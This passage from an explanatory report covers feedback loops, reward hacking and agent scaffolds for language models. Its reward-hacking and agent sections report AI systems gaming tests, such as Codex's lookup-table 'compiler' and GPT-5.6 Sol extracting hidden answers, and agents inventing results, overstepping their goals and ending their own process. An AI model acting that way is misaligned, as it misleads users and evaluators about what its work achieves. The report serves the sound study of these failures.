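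The content of the feedback mattered much less. On graph colouring, the model solved 40% of the problems with 15 retries and 34% with a full list of errors. On the Game of 24, telling the model the value of its failed expression, rather than only that it was wrong, added two points, which is well within the range of chance. There are up to 7,680 ways to combine four numbers (24 orders, 64 choices of operations and 5 ways to place the brackets), so ruling one out leaves almost all of them to search. On a five-option question, each rejected answer removes a much larger share of the possibilities, which is one reason Stechly and colleagues avoided multiple-choice tests.

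Retries also use fewer tokens. A prompt that contains the whole history grows with every round, so the total number of tokens grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds. The retry prompt stays the same length, so it is reasonable to compare 25 retries with 15 rounds of feedback. In that comparison, retries did better on three of the four problems.

In Blocksworld tests by Stechly and colleagues, GPT-4 solved 87% of the problems when the prompt included the first error in its plan, compared with 68% for 15 retries alone and 72% for 25. A plan with one impossible move may still be right up to that point, so reporting the first bad move shows the model how much it can keep. The researchers conclude that most of the improvement comes from having enough guesses and a sound checker, which understates how much this feedback helped.

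Mystery Blocksworld problems have the same structure as Blocksworld problems, with the names of actions and conditions disguised. The checker reports the same kinds of errors just as accurately, but it might now report that the action "succumb" is not allowed because "pain" is not true. With these names, GPT-4 could no longer use the feedback. It solved 8% of the problems with feedback and 9% with retries.

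### Perfect feedback and 19 models

Jiang and colleagues studied this difference directly. In most earlier studies, a revision could have failed either because the feedback was poor or because the model used it badly. Madaan and colleagues had blamed poor feedback for nearly all the failures they examined, and Kamoi and colleagues also saw feedback as the bottleneck. Jiang and colleagues ruled out poor feedback by choosing requirements that a program can check completely. They used the same fixed rules to generate the feedback and to decide whether the final text had succeeded.

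The experiment is a large version of the word-counting loop for the water bottle. It has three families of tasks, with 480 tasks in each:

- Exact-length tasks set a word count between 10 and 500 and three to five words or phrases that the text must contain.
- Lexical tasks require certain words to appear, in some cases at a given position or at the end of a sentence.
- Compositional tasks set the number of sentences and also forbid certain words or limit the length of each sentence.

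Each model wrote its own first draft. If a draft failed, the model received that draft and a report of every error in it. For a length error, the report gave the current word count, the target and the number of words to add or remove. The loop stopped at the first draft that met all the requirements, or after eight revisions. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of successful first drafts, followed by the percentage of tasks solved by the end of the loop.

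| Model | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional | Average at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 → 99.6 | 71.9 → 99.8 | 96.5 → 100 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 → 99.0 | 52.9 → 98.8 | 98.5 → 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7 → 96.2 | 51.3 → 82.3 | 96.9 → 99.8 | 92.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 → 79.4 | 33.3 → 50.8 | 71.3 → 97.3 | 75.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3 → 88.1 | 16.0 → 42.9 | 56.9 → 86.7 | 72.6 |
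| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9 → 43.0 | 47.3 → 65.4 | 91.9 → 98.5 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8 → 30.0 | 24.6 → 40.2 | 75.0 → 97.9 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.3 → 15.6 | 28.3 → 43.3 | 40.6 → 70.6 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2 → 1.5 | 22.7 → 24.2 | 26.0 → 26.5 | 17.4 |

Even the strongest models almost never hit an exact word count on the first attempt, but with the revision loop they did so routinely. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 63% of the exact-length tasks after two revisions and 96% after four. On the compositional tasks, its first drafts were already so good that the loop improved them little.

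Jiang and colleagues did not compare the loop with independent retries, but their first-draft results allow a rough comparison. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same 5.2% chance of solving each exact-length task in one draft, nine independent drafts would solve 38% of the tasks. Differences in difficulty between tasks could only lower that figure. The loop solved 99.6%, so the feedback must have guided the revisions. For Qwen3 14B, the same calculation gives at most 19%, and the loop solved 15.6%, so eight exact reports may have helped that model no more than eight new attempts would have.

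### Identical drafts

A model that writes good first drafts has less to repair, so final scores alone do not show which model revises best. Jiang and colleagues therefore gave different models the same drafts for 240 exact-length tasks. They paired Llama 3.1 8B with each of three other open models, and both models in each pair revised both sets of drafts.

| Other model | Llama's drafts: Llama / other model | Other model's drafts: Llama / other model |
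|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 76.2% / 17.1% | 84.6% / 15.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 76.2% / 33.8% | 81.2% / 25.4% |
| GLM-4 9B | 76.2% / 12.9% | 85.4% / 8.3% |

Llama won every comparison by at least 42 points, although it was the smallest of the four models. It did no worse with the other models' drafts than with its own, so better first drafts cannot explain its lead.

These tests cover only one kind of task, so they don't show that Llama 3.1 8B is the better model in general. Its lead over Qwen3 14B was much smaller on the lexical tasks. Jiang and colleagues also switched off the long chain of thought in locally run models that allowed it, so the Qwen3 scores show how those models revise without extended reasoning, which may be far from their best.

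### From a report to an edit

To see what the models did with the reports, Jiang and colleagues took fixed texts and asked for changes of between 1 and 50 words in either direction. Write d for a draft's word count minus the target, and a for the change in word count that the model makes. The new error is

d′ = d + a

so the right edit is a = −d. The water bottle description had 57 words instead of 50, so d is 7 and the model should remove exactly seven words.

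The models missed the requested length in different and fairly consistent ways. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged when asked for anything from removing 10 words to adding 20. Qwen3 32B, the larger model, could cut too much when asked to shorten a text and add too little when asked to lengthen it, so its errors were not just smaller versions of the other model's.

The base version of Llama 3.1 8B, before it was trained to follow instructions, changed the length in the right direction 31% of the time. After that training, it did so 90% of the time. For Qwen3 8B, the rate rose only from 39% to 47%. Instruction training made Qwen less likely to increase the error, but also more likely to leave the word count unchanged.

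The models' internal activations suggest that the failure often comes after the model has registered the report. Jiang and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to tell whether a draft was too long or too short from the activations just before the model began to write. The probe was right 88% of the time for the instruction-trained Qwen3 8B, which edited in the right direction in fewer than half of cases, and 90% of the time for the Llama base model. But a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, so these results don't show where the process fails.

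The evidence so far concerns words and sentences that a program can count, but models can also have trouble using good feedback on other tasks. *Feedback Friction* (2025), which Jiang and colleagues also cite, found that models can keep wrong answers even after targeted critiques written with access to the correct answers.

### Drafts that come back

In most failed runs, the model repeated an earlier draft character for character at least once, despite having an accurate report of what was wrong with it. This happened in 85% of failed runs on exact-length tasks, 79% on lexical tasks and 90% on compositional tasks. On all three, the most common ending was three identical drafts in a row, which accounted for about half of the failures on lexical tasks and 71% on compositional ones. Some other runs cycled through two to four drafts.

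Among exact-length runs that were still failing after four revisions, Jiang and colleagues found that the odds of success in the remaining rounds were about a twentieth as high for runs made up entirely of repeats as for runs with none. They adjusted for each run's distance from its target, among other things. This association doesn't show that repetition causes failure, since a model may repeat itself because it is stuck for some other reason.

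One possible cause of the repetition is that the old drafts in the prompt give the model text to copy. Jiang and colleagues tested this by deleting the earlier drafts and reports once a run had begun to repeat itself, while keeping the task, the current draft and its report. On selected exact-length tasks, the chance that the model wrote something new at the next step rose by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and by 49 for GLM-4 9B. Final success rose much less, from 10.8% to 21.7% for Llama and from 3.3% to 8.3% for GLM.

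On other tasks, deleting the history sometimes made repetition more common, partly because it can recreate the prompt that has just produced a repeat. This happens when a model returns its first draft unchanged at the first revision. The locally run models always chose the most likely token, so they usually gave the same reply to the same prompt.

Extra rounds rarely helped runs that had already failed. Jiang and colleagues continued 144 of them for up to 32 revisions. Twelve succeeded, including ten from Llama 3.1 8B. Another 19 ran out of context.

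## What goes wrong when the feedback is faulty?

A loop improves whatever its feedback rewards. If the feedback contains mistakes, the score can keep rising while the work stays the same or gets worse. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing tasks that a program can check completely, but most tasks have no such check. For those, the scaffold relies on a substitute for the real goal, such as a model's rating or a set of tests that covers only part of the job. *Reward hacking* means raising the substitute score without doing better at the real task. The term comes from research on training, but it also happens in loops that never change the model's parameters.

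### How selection favours mistakes

Suppose a judge's score for a draft is the draft's true quality plus an error:

score = quality + error

When a scaffold keeps the highest-scoring of many drafts, the winner tends to be both better than average and overrated by the judge. If draft quality and the judge's error are independent and follow the same bell curve, each accounts for half of the winner's expected lead in score over the average draft. With ten drafts, the winner's true quality is about 1.1 standard deviations above average, and the judge overrates it by the same amount. With a hundred drafts, both figures rise to about 1.8, so the larger pool gives a better winner but a less accurate score.

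Quality can fall too. Suppose one draft in a hundred contains a trick that earns full marks but makes the draft worthless. The chance that at least one draft contains the trick is 1% with one draft, 10% with ten and 63% with a hundred, and the judge picks such a draft whenever there is one. A revision loop may find the trick sooner, because the judge's comments steer each new draft towards what the judge scores highly.

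Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a judge that adds the same amount to every score still ranks the drafts correctly. Errors do harm only if they favour some drafts over others and the loop can produce those drafts. In one of Wahi's cases, a change to a prompt raised the share of explanations that a judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system was no more precise at identifying defects than before.

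### Essays and translations

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested a revision loop on 23 essays that students wrote for college applications. The same model, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, served as both judge and author. The judge commented on the essay and scored it out of ten, the author rewrote it, and they repeated this five times. Human raters then scored every version by the same criteria, without seeing the conversation behind it.

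GPT-3.5 scored its rewritten essays much higher than the human raters did, and the human scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. GPT-4 also overrated its essays, but by less, and their human scores rose in the later rounds.

Pan and colleagues suggest that judge and author share blind spots because they are the same model, but the conversation history seems to matter more. They also had GPT-3.5 score the essays one at a time, outside the loop, and those scores stayed close to the human ones. If the model simply judged essays badly, it would have overrated them there too. When judge and author saw different numbers of earlier versions, the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones was no longer statistically significant, though each such setting had only 23 essays.

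A score can also be accurate but incomplete. Pan and colleagues describe a separate 2024 experiment, by Alexander Pan and others, in which a model repeatedly rewrote tweets to attract more engagement from simulated readers. The tweets also became more toxic.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured how far models overrate their own work as they revise it. They defined this bias as the model's score minus the true score, on average. One of their tasks was translation into English from Yoruba and three other languages. A perfect translation scored 0. Translations lost one point for each minor error and five for each major error, down to a minimum of −25.

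One Yoruba sentence is about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4 first translated it as "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes". Both GPT-4 and a human rater scored this translation −11. After two revisions, the translation still described four rats developing diabetes, and the human score was still −11, but GPT-4 now scored it 0.

Over ten rounds, GPT-4's average bias on a human-rated sample of Yoruba translations rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points, and Gemini's rose from 9.6 to 17.6. GPT-3.5's rose from 19.6 to 21.9, with little room left on a 25-point scale. The translations did not measurably improve in the human scores, which came from one graduate student, but they became more fluent and easier to understand according to an automatic measure.

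Xu and colleagues interpret the growing bias as a model's preference for its own writing, but selection probably explains part of it. The scaffold accepted a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version, and even a judge with random errors would become less accurate under that rule. In another of their tests, which involved no revision, Llama 2 7B wrote several translations and picked the one it rated highest. Its bias rose from 8.8 points with one translation to 20.9 with the best of 32.

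Separate evidence suggests that models prefer certain styles. When GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini paraphrased another system's translations, quality fell, but the models rated the results as improvements.

These experiments used models from 2023 and early 2024, but self-preference has persisted since then. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which covers models that process images as well as text, found relatively strong self-preference in Gemini 2.5 Pro and weak self-preference in GPT-4o. It measured only single judgements, so it can't show whether the preference still grows over rounds of revision.

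### Code that passes the tests

For newer models, the best evidence on long loops comes from programming. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 tasks that ranged from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run one set of tests as often as they liked, and each of those tests covered a single feature. A hidden set tested the same features in combination. For a database, a visible test might join two tables, while a hidden test might join them, group the rows and filter the groups. Zhao and colleagues measured the gap as

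gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on hidden tests

The agents used GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and several other models, and nearly all passed almost every visible test. The gap between visible and hidden test results was 43 to 48 percentage points for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and tended to be wider for weaker models and larger programs.

In the most extreme case, OpenAI's agent Codex was asked to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" only looked up these results. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

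Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores reward hacking. This uses the term loosely, because an agent can write an incomplete program without trying to game anything, though the user is misled in both cases.

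An earlier version of the *SpecBench* study measured how the gap between visible and hidden success rates changes as a run gets longer. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 tried to speed up 43 pieces of code for graphics processors. The visible score was the speed of each piece on its own, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole model that used it. The gap grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. In *SpecBench* itself, the gap persisted in all settings and grew in several, but stayed fairly flat in others.

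*ImpossibleBench* (2025) tests for deliberate cheating with tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by violating the instructions. GPT-5 cheated on 54.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench. Newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, so more capable models do not always cheat more.

### A measurement that depends on cheating

Cheating also makes it hard to tell what a model can do. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, summarises a model's ability as a *time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of each task by how long human experts take to complete it. METR then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to task length, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

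METR (2026) detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than by any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. In some tasks, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate for the model depended on how it counted these attempts.

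| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating, so 11.3 hours could be too low. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks, which matter most for a strong model. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and its tasks are unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. METR also believes that the prompts in a scaffold can affect how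 often a model cheats.

### False lessons in memory

Unlike a wrong score, which affects one task, a wrong lesson in an agent's memory can affect every later attempt. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) looked for such lessons in published logs of Reflexion, a method in which an agent reads its notes on earlier failures before trying again. The logs record GPT-3.5's attempts at 134 household tasks in ALFWorld. In 50 of the tasks, the agent failed at least once and wrote a reflection. In 16 of those 50, at least half of the reflections after the first were near-copies of earlier ones.

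None of the 121 reflections from these 16 tasks named the object the agent was supposed to handle. In one task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, but all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. The simulator gave the correct instructions again at the start of every trial, but the agent kept following its reflections.

To test whether the notes caused the failures, Dixit and colleagues ran the 16 tasks again and wiped the memory before each trial. Two tasks that had taken seven and eight trials with the notes now took one trial each. The agent did not solve the other 14 within ten trials, and Dixit and colleagues conclude that those were too hard for it with or without memory.

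That conclusion is doubtful because their results conflict. They count none of the 16 tasks as solved in the original runs, but they also list how many trials each one took to solve, fewer than ten for 12 of them. If those trial counts are right, the agent did better with its faulty notes than without any. The two tasks that became easier are still good evidence that a false note can do harm, but not that it usually does.

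Dixit and colleagues also tried to improve the notes, but accurate notes did little for an agent that couldn't carry out the task. They wrote a program that searched the log for actions that had no effect or that the agent kept repeating, and added these to the reflection prompt. The share of reflections that named the right object rose to 86%, and the share of near-copies fell from 64% to 10%, but the agent solved only 3 of the 16 tasks. Making the agent quote the step that failed led to 2 solved tasks, the same as wiping the memory. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a similar remedy, requiring the agent to cite evidence for each reflection. A newer model, GPT-4o-mini, named the right object every time without help but also solved only 2 tasks.

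*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested 11 current models for a subtler mistake, learning a lesson from bad luck. In each of 256 invented situations, an agent could choose between two tools, and a log of at least 180 runs per tool showed which was more reliable. The more reliable tool then failed once by chance, and the model wrote a lesson about the failure. A fresh session of the same model received the log, the last result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

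With that lesson in the prompt, the models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. When an irrelevant note replaced the lesson and the log and last result stayed the same, they chose it 0.4% of the time. The effect was much smaller when the log stated that failures were independent. Without that statement, avoiding a tool that has just failed is not clearly a mistake, since the tool might be broken. Six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, showed the effect, but it was small or absent in the Claude 5.5 models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

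Changing the instructions for writing lessons lowered the rate. It fell to 7.5% when Nakayashiki asked the models to judge the decision only by what the agent had known at the time, and to 3.1% with a neutral instruction that also allowed the model to write that nothing needed to change. Each model read only one lesson, once, so the experiment can't show whether such errors build up.

Errors might build up even if someone deletes the false lesson. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou describe in *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) how an agent that follows a bad rule leaves a record of bad actions, from which it may later infer the same rule. Their remedy is to keep records of what happened, write new advice for each task, and discard it afterwards. They compared this with storing only records, only lessons, or both, using three models on three sets of tasks. The remedy had the highest success rate in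 eight of the nine combinations of model and task set. Storing only lessons did worse than storing only records in seven.

Memory was still useful overall. In the same experiments, Reflexion beat a plain agent in all nine combinations, though once by only 0.3 points. ExpeL, a method that stores general rules, did the most damage. With Llama 4 Scout on ALFWorld, it scored 7.2%, compared with 29.3% for the plain agent. But with Qwen3-Coder-Next, it raised the score from 70.4% to 88.0%.

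### A different judge or a hidden test

A separate judge should help if it makes different mistakes from the model that wrote the answer. Xu and colleagues replaced self-criticism with comments from another model, and the translations improved round after round. But that model had access to a correct translation, so the test shows that better information helps, and doesn't show whether a separate judge would help without it.

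Judges without such information can share the same weaknesses. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models to win a judge's approval for their answers to GSM8K problems. The approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, but only 20% of the answers were right. A strict panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers this training produced. That share may be lower in an ordinary revision loop, because training optimizes against a judge more strongly than a few rounds of revision do, and because Zhou suppressed the models' reasoning.

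Tuning a judge to agree with people doesn't fully fix faulty feedback either. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a judge that matched human labels on 80% of the 15 cases used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

Zhao and colleagues had the agent review its own run for signs of reward hacking after every jump in the score. With this review, the share of runs that improved only the visible score fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on the graphics code, but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of algorithm problems.

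The evidence is stronger for a hidden second measure, at least for detecting the problem. Human ratings revealed the inflated scores for essays and translations, hidden tests revealed the faulty programs, and a comparison with the correct answers revealed the judges' errors in Zhou's experiment. The second measure has to stay out of the loop, because using it to select drafts would start to favor those that benefit from its errors too. Adding harder tests to the visible set had mixed results in *SpecBench*. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 for a database but grew by 25 points for the C compiler.

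*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a system that rewrites its own scaffold and uses separate signals for solving tasks and for selecting new versions. Reward hacking declined over successive versions on tasks that weren't used to select them. The experiment doesn't show which changes caused the decline, so it is only weak evidence that separate signals reduce reward hacking.

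### Stopping early and keeping the best draft

Capping the number of rounds limits how far a score can drift from the truth. On the graphics code, the gap grew between 10 and 100 steps, and human ratings of GPT-3.5's essays fell in the last round. Both results suggest that a cap would help, but neither experiment compared different caps directly. A cap can also cut off real progress, since human raters found that GPT-4's essays were still improving in the later rounds. The best cap probably depends on the model and the judge. Stroebl and colleagues found a similar dependence for the best number of attempts, and showed how extra samples can let wrong answers past a faulty verifier.

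Keeping the best draft instead of the last protects good work from a bad revision only if the score can identify the best draft. Xu and colleagues kept a revision only when its score rose, and the bias still grew. In *SpecBench*, Zhao and colleagues compared a search that returned the last program with one that returned the program with the highest visible score. The choice made little difference for Claude Code, but for Codex, returning the highest-scoring program led to the largest gap of the three search methods tested.

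Earlier in the C compiler run, for example, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search discarded it in favour of the lookup table, which scored higher on the visible tests.

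## Can prompts and a loop turn a language model into an agent?

An *agent* is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by acting on its surroundings and observing the results. A single call to a language model doesn't do this, but a short program can come close by repeatedly prompting the model for its next action. Such programs drew a lot of interest in spring 2023. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) tested four of these agents on 12 tasks each, and they succeeded in 9 of the 48 attempts. The programs supplied persistence, memory and tools, but the models often chose poor actions and failed to detect when they were stuck.

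### The agent loop

One of the 12 tasks was to find out from Wikipedia how many valid votes Austrians cast in their 2022 presidential election. A static scaffold for this needs about a dozen lines of pseudocode, in which each use of `model` is one call:

```
goal = "Find the number of valid votes in Austria's 2022 presidential election"
tasks = model("List the steps for this goal", goal)
memory = []
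repeat at most 50 times:
    prompt = instructions + goal + tasks + memory
    thought, action = model(prompt)
    if action is "finish": return the answer it contains
    observation = run_tool(action)
    memory = memory + [thought, action, observation]
    tasks = model("Update the task list", goal, tasks, observation)
return "No answer after 50 steps"
```

In the first round, the model might write that Wikipedia probably has a page on the election and give a search command. The program runs the search and adds the result to the memory. In the second round, the prompt contains the top of the page, and the model might give a command to open the section with the results. The rounds continue until the model writes "finish" with a number or the program reaches its limit of 50 rounds.

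The survey *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes the same cycle with four formulas. Let S be the state of the outside world, O what the agent observes of it, M the memory, Z the thought, A the action and E the feedback from an action. At step t,

Oₜ = Φ(Sₜ)

Mₜ = μ(Mₜ₋₁, Oₜ, Zₜ₋₁, Eₜ₋₁)

Zₜ ~ P(Zₜ | Mₜ, Oₜ)

Aₜ ~ π(Aₜ | Zₜ, Mₜ)

The sign "~" means the system samples from a probability distribution. In the pseudocode, ordinary code carries out the first two formulas, which turn the world into text and update the memory. The model does the sampling in the last two. The table divides the properties of an agent in the same way.

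| Property | Source in this loop |
|---|---|
| Goal | The user writes it, and the program repeats it in every prompt |
| Persistence | The program, by calling the model again |
| Observation | The program, by turning the results of tools into text |
| Memory | The program stores it, and the model has to use it |
| Plan | The model writes the task list, and the program keeps it |
| Choice of action | The model |
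| Execution of the action | The program |
| Recognition of mistakes | The model |
| Stopping | The model, or the program's limit |

The memory can outgrow the context. When that happened in the simplest scaffold that Kinniment and colleagues used, the program deleted the earliest actions.

A system can have all these parts and still not behave like an agent. For example, the model could write "finish" with an invented number in the first round, and the program would return that number. The essay *Scaffolded LLMs* therefore uses the term "language agent" only for a system that uses such a scaffold to act as an agent. It uses "broken language agent" for a system that has the scaffold but doesn't act as an agent.

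### Thought, action and observation

The request for a thought before each action comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a method tested mainly with Google's PaLM-540B. The prompt contains one to six worked examples in which a person has written down thoughts, actions and the resulting observations. The model continues in the same format with a new task.

In the simulated households of ALFWorld, for instance, the task might be to put a spray bottle on the toilet. The model writes that a spray bottle is likely to be in a cabinet or on the countertop, and then goes to cabinet 1. The simulator's output lists a cloth, a bar of soap and a soap bottle in the cabinet, so the model tries the next place.

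ReAct lets the model choose from 𝒜 ∪ ℒ, where 𝒜 is the set of actions the environment accepts and ℒ is the set of all possible texts. A thought is a choice from ℒ. It changes nothing in the environment and produces no observation, but it stays in the context and can influence later actions. Together, the thoughts form a chain of thought that the model writes in pieces, with new information arriving between them.

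Yao and colleagues compared ReAct with acting alone and reasoning alone on HotpotQA, ALFWorld, WebShop (a simulated shop) and FEVER (judging whether Wikipedia supports a claim). The figures are success rates in percent.

| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 25.7 | 58.9 | 45 | 30.1 |
| Chain of thought only | 29.4 | 56.3 | – | – |
| Vote among 21 chains of thought | 33.4 | 60.4 | – | – |
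| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 | 71 | 40.0 |

Thoughts helped most on the two tasks that required many actions. The ALFWorld scores are the best from six versions of each prompt, which makes both methods look better than they did on average. ReAct averaged 57% across its six versions, and its worst version scored 48%, still higher than the best version without thoughts.

On HotpotQA, ReAct did slightly worse than a plain chain of thought, even though it could search Wikipedia. Yao and colleagues read 50 right and 50 wrong answers from each method to find out why. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures with chain of thought and none with ReAct. However, reasoning errors caused 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for chain of thought. In some of these ReAct runs, the model kept repeating earlier thoughts and actions. Another 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned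 nothing useful.

The two methods therefore failed for different reasons, and combining them worked better than either alone. The best score on HotpotQA, 35.1%, came from a fixed rule that switched to the vote if ReAct had no answer after seven steps.

### How much the worked examples contribute

In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) doubted that the thoughts were responsible for ReAct's success. They changed the worked examples for ALFWorld and tested newer models. In one version, they put all the guidance at the start of the example rather than between actions. In another, they replaced each thought with a stock phrase that had no information about the task. In a third, both examples showed a different type of household task.

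| Model | Original examples | Guidance at the start | Stock phrases | Examples of a different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.7 | 61.9 | 41 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 | 23.3 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6 | 50 | 30 | 6.6 |

All three GPT models did better when the guidance came at the start, so alternating thoughts with actions was not essential. The evidence on whether the content of the thoughts matters is mixed. Stock phrases made little difference to the GPT-3.5 models and may have helped GPT-4, but Claude's success rate fell by almost half. Verma and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Claude on only 60 tasks each, so smaller differences could be due to chance.

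The last column shows a much larger effect. The six task types in ALFWorld share most of their actions, yet no model solved more than 6.6% of the tasks when both examples came from a different type. GPT-3.5 Instruct's success rate at putting away two objects fell from 52% to 9% when the examples showed how to put away one.

Verma and colleagues conclude that the models were retrieving patterns from the examples rather than reasoning. The experiment doesn't rule out some reasoning, since a model that reasons could also infer the wrong task from misleading examples. But it does show that much of the planning was already in the examples. A programmer who knows the kind of task in advance can write a suitable procedure into them, and the model then only needs to fill in the objects and places.

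### Auto-GPT and BabyAGI

Toran Richards released Auto-GPT on 30 March 2023, and Yohei Nakajima released BabyAGI three days later. Both were meant to do more than a prompt written for one known type of task. A user would state a goal, and the program would have the model divide it into tasks and work through them without further instructions. *Igniting Language Intelligence* (2023) lists BabyAGI as a task-management agent that uses GPT-4 and prompting, without further training. BabyAGI's memory relies on vector search, which finds stored text that is similar in meaning.

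An agent that chooses its own tasks can do things the user never asked for. *Scaffolded LLMs* recounts Dan Neidle's claim that he asked Auto-GPT to find people advertising tax avoidance schemes, and that it found them and then tried to report them to the UK tax authority. This is one user's story, but it shows how loosely a goal in ordinary language can limit a program's actions.

Tests by Kinniment and colleagues at METR (formerly ARC Evals) give firmer evidence about this kind of design, although they used their own agents. They wanted to know whether agents could gain resources and copy themselves without human help. Three of their agents used versions of GPT-4 and one used Claude. The agents could run commands on a virtual machine, and three could also browse the web and delegate subtasks.

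All four agents found a password in a file system. At least one agent made a phone call through an online service, listed the most-read BBC articles and found the Austrian vote count. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks, which included counting the dogs in a picture and setting up a Bitcoin wallet.

Repetition was a common reason for failure. For one agent, more than half of the unfinished tasks ended in a loop of repeated actions. Kinniment and colleagues always had the models pick the most likely token, and noted that a small change in this setting might affect the problem. Yao and colleagues suspected that the same way of picking tokens caused the repetition in ReAct, and suggested comparing several likely continuations. The program could detect an exact repeat with one more line of code, but the model would still have to produce a better action.

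Other runs lost information the task depended on. In a phishing test conducted with a student's consent, an agent delegated research on the student without naming the student's university. It then researched a different person with the same name and based its phishing email on that person. This early mistake affected many of the run's more than one hundred actions.

The agents were also bad at judging whether they had finished. One invented names and email addresses instead of finding a company's new employees, and another described the steps of a task without carrying them out. On the Austrian question, an agent that hadn't scrolled far enough down the page decided to wait for the election results, which had been public for months. The stop rule in the pseudocode would accept the invented names, because it checks only whether the model has written "finish".

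Sometimes an agent misunderstood its own situation. One had to make sure that its scaffold would restart after a crash, and it tested its solution by issuing a command to end the scaffold's process. The agent would have shut itself down if the real scaffold had not been running on a different machine.

### Teams with different roles

A scaffold can also divide the work among several agents. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* distinguishes cooperative role-playing, as in the CAMEL system, from teams that follow written operating procedures, as in MetaGPT. A role is usually a paragraph in the prompt. If "the researcher" and "the reviewer" are calls to the same model, their different job titles give them no new knowledge, and they may make the same mistakes, as copies of a model do in a debate.

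Dividing the work among agents does help with the limited context, because each agent can start with an empty one. In the delegation scaffold that Kinniment and colleagues used, a new agent received its instructions but could not see the earlier actions of the agent that created it, so any missing detail had to come in a message. The agents frequently left out crucial information such as account credentials. The phishing agent made a similar mistake when it omitted the university. Using several agents therefore adds a new way to lose the goal, and the program that runs them has to determine what information each one needs.

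### Fixed steps against chosen steps

In the agent loop, the model chooses the next action. A programmer can avoid some of its bad choices by setting the steps in advance. Two systems from 2024 show the difference on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues.

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) let the model choose every command. In each round the model writes a thought and a command, and the program returns the result. They found that models worked poorly with an ordinary command line, so they built a simpler interface. It shows at most 100 lines of a file at a time, lets the model replace a range of lines with one command, and rejects edits that introduce certain errors. It also shortens all but the last five results to one line each.

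GPT-4 Turbo solved only 2.7% of the issues when a search program picked the relevant files and the model wrote its fix without further interaction. Putting the same model in a loop with an ordinary command line raised this to 11.0%, and this system's better interface raised it to 18.0%.

A bad interface could lower the model's success rate. One version showed search results one at a time, as many text editors do, and the model often stepped through every match until it ran out of money or context. It solved 12.0% of the issues, compared with 15.7% when it had no special search commands.

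Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, took the choice of steps away from the model. They argued that an agent may take 30 or 40 turns over one issue, which makes it hard to find where it went wrong, and that one mistaken step can mislead all the later ones. Their program always follows the same sequence:
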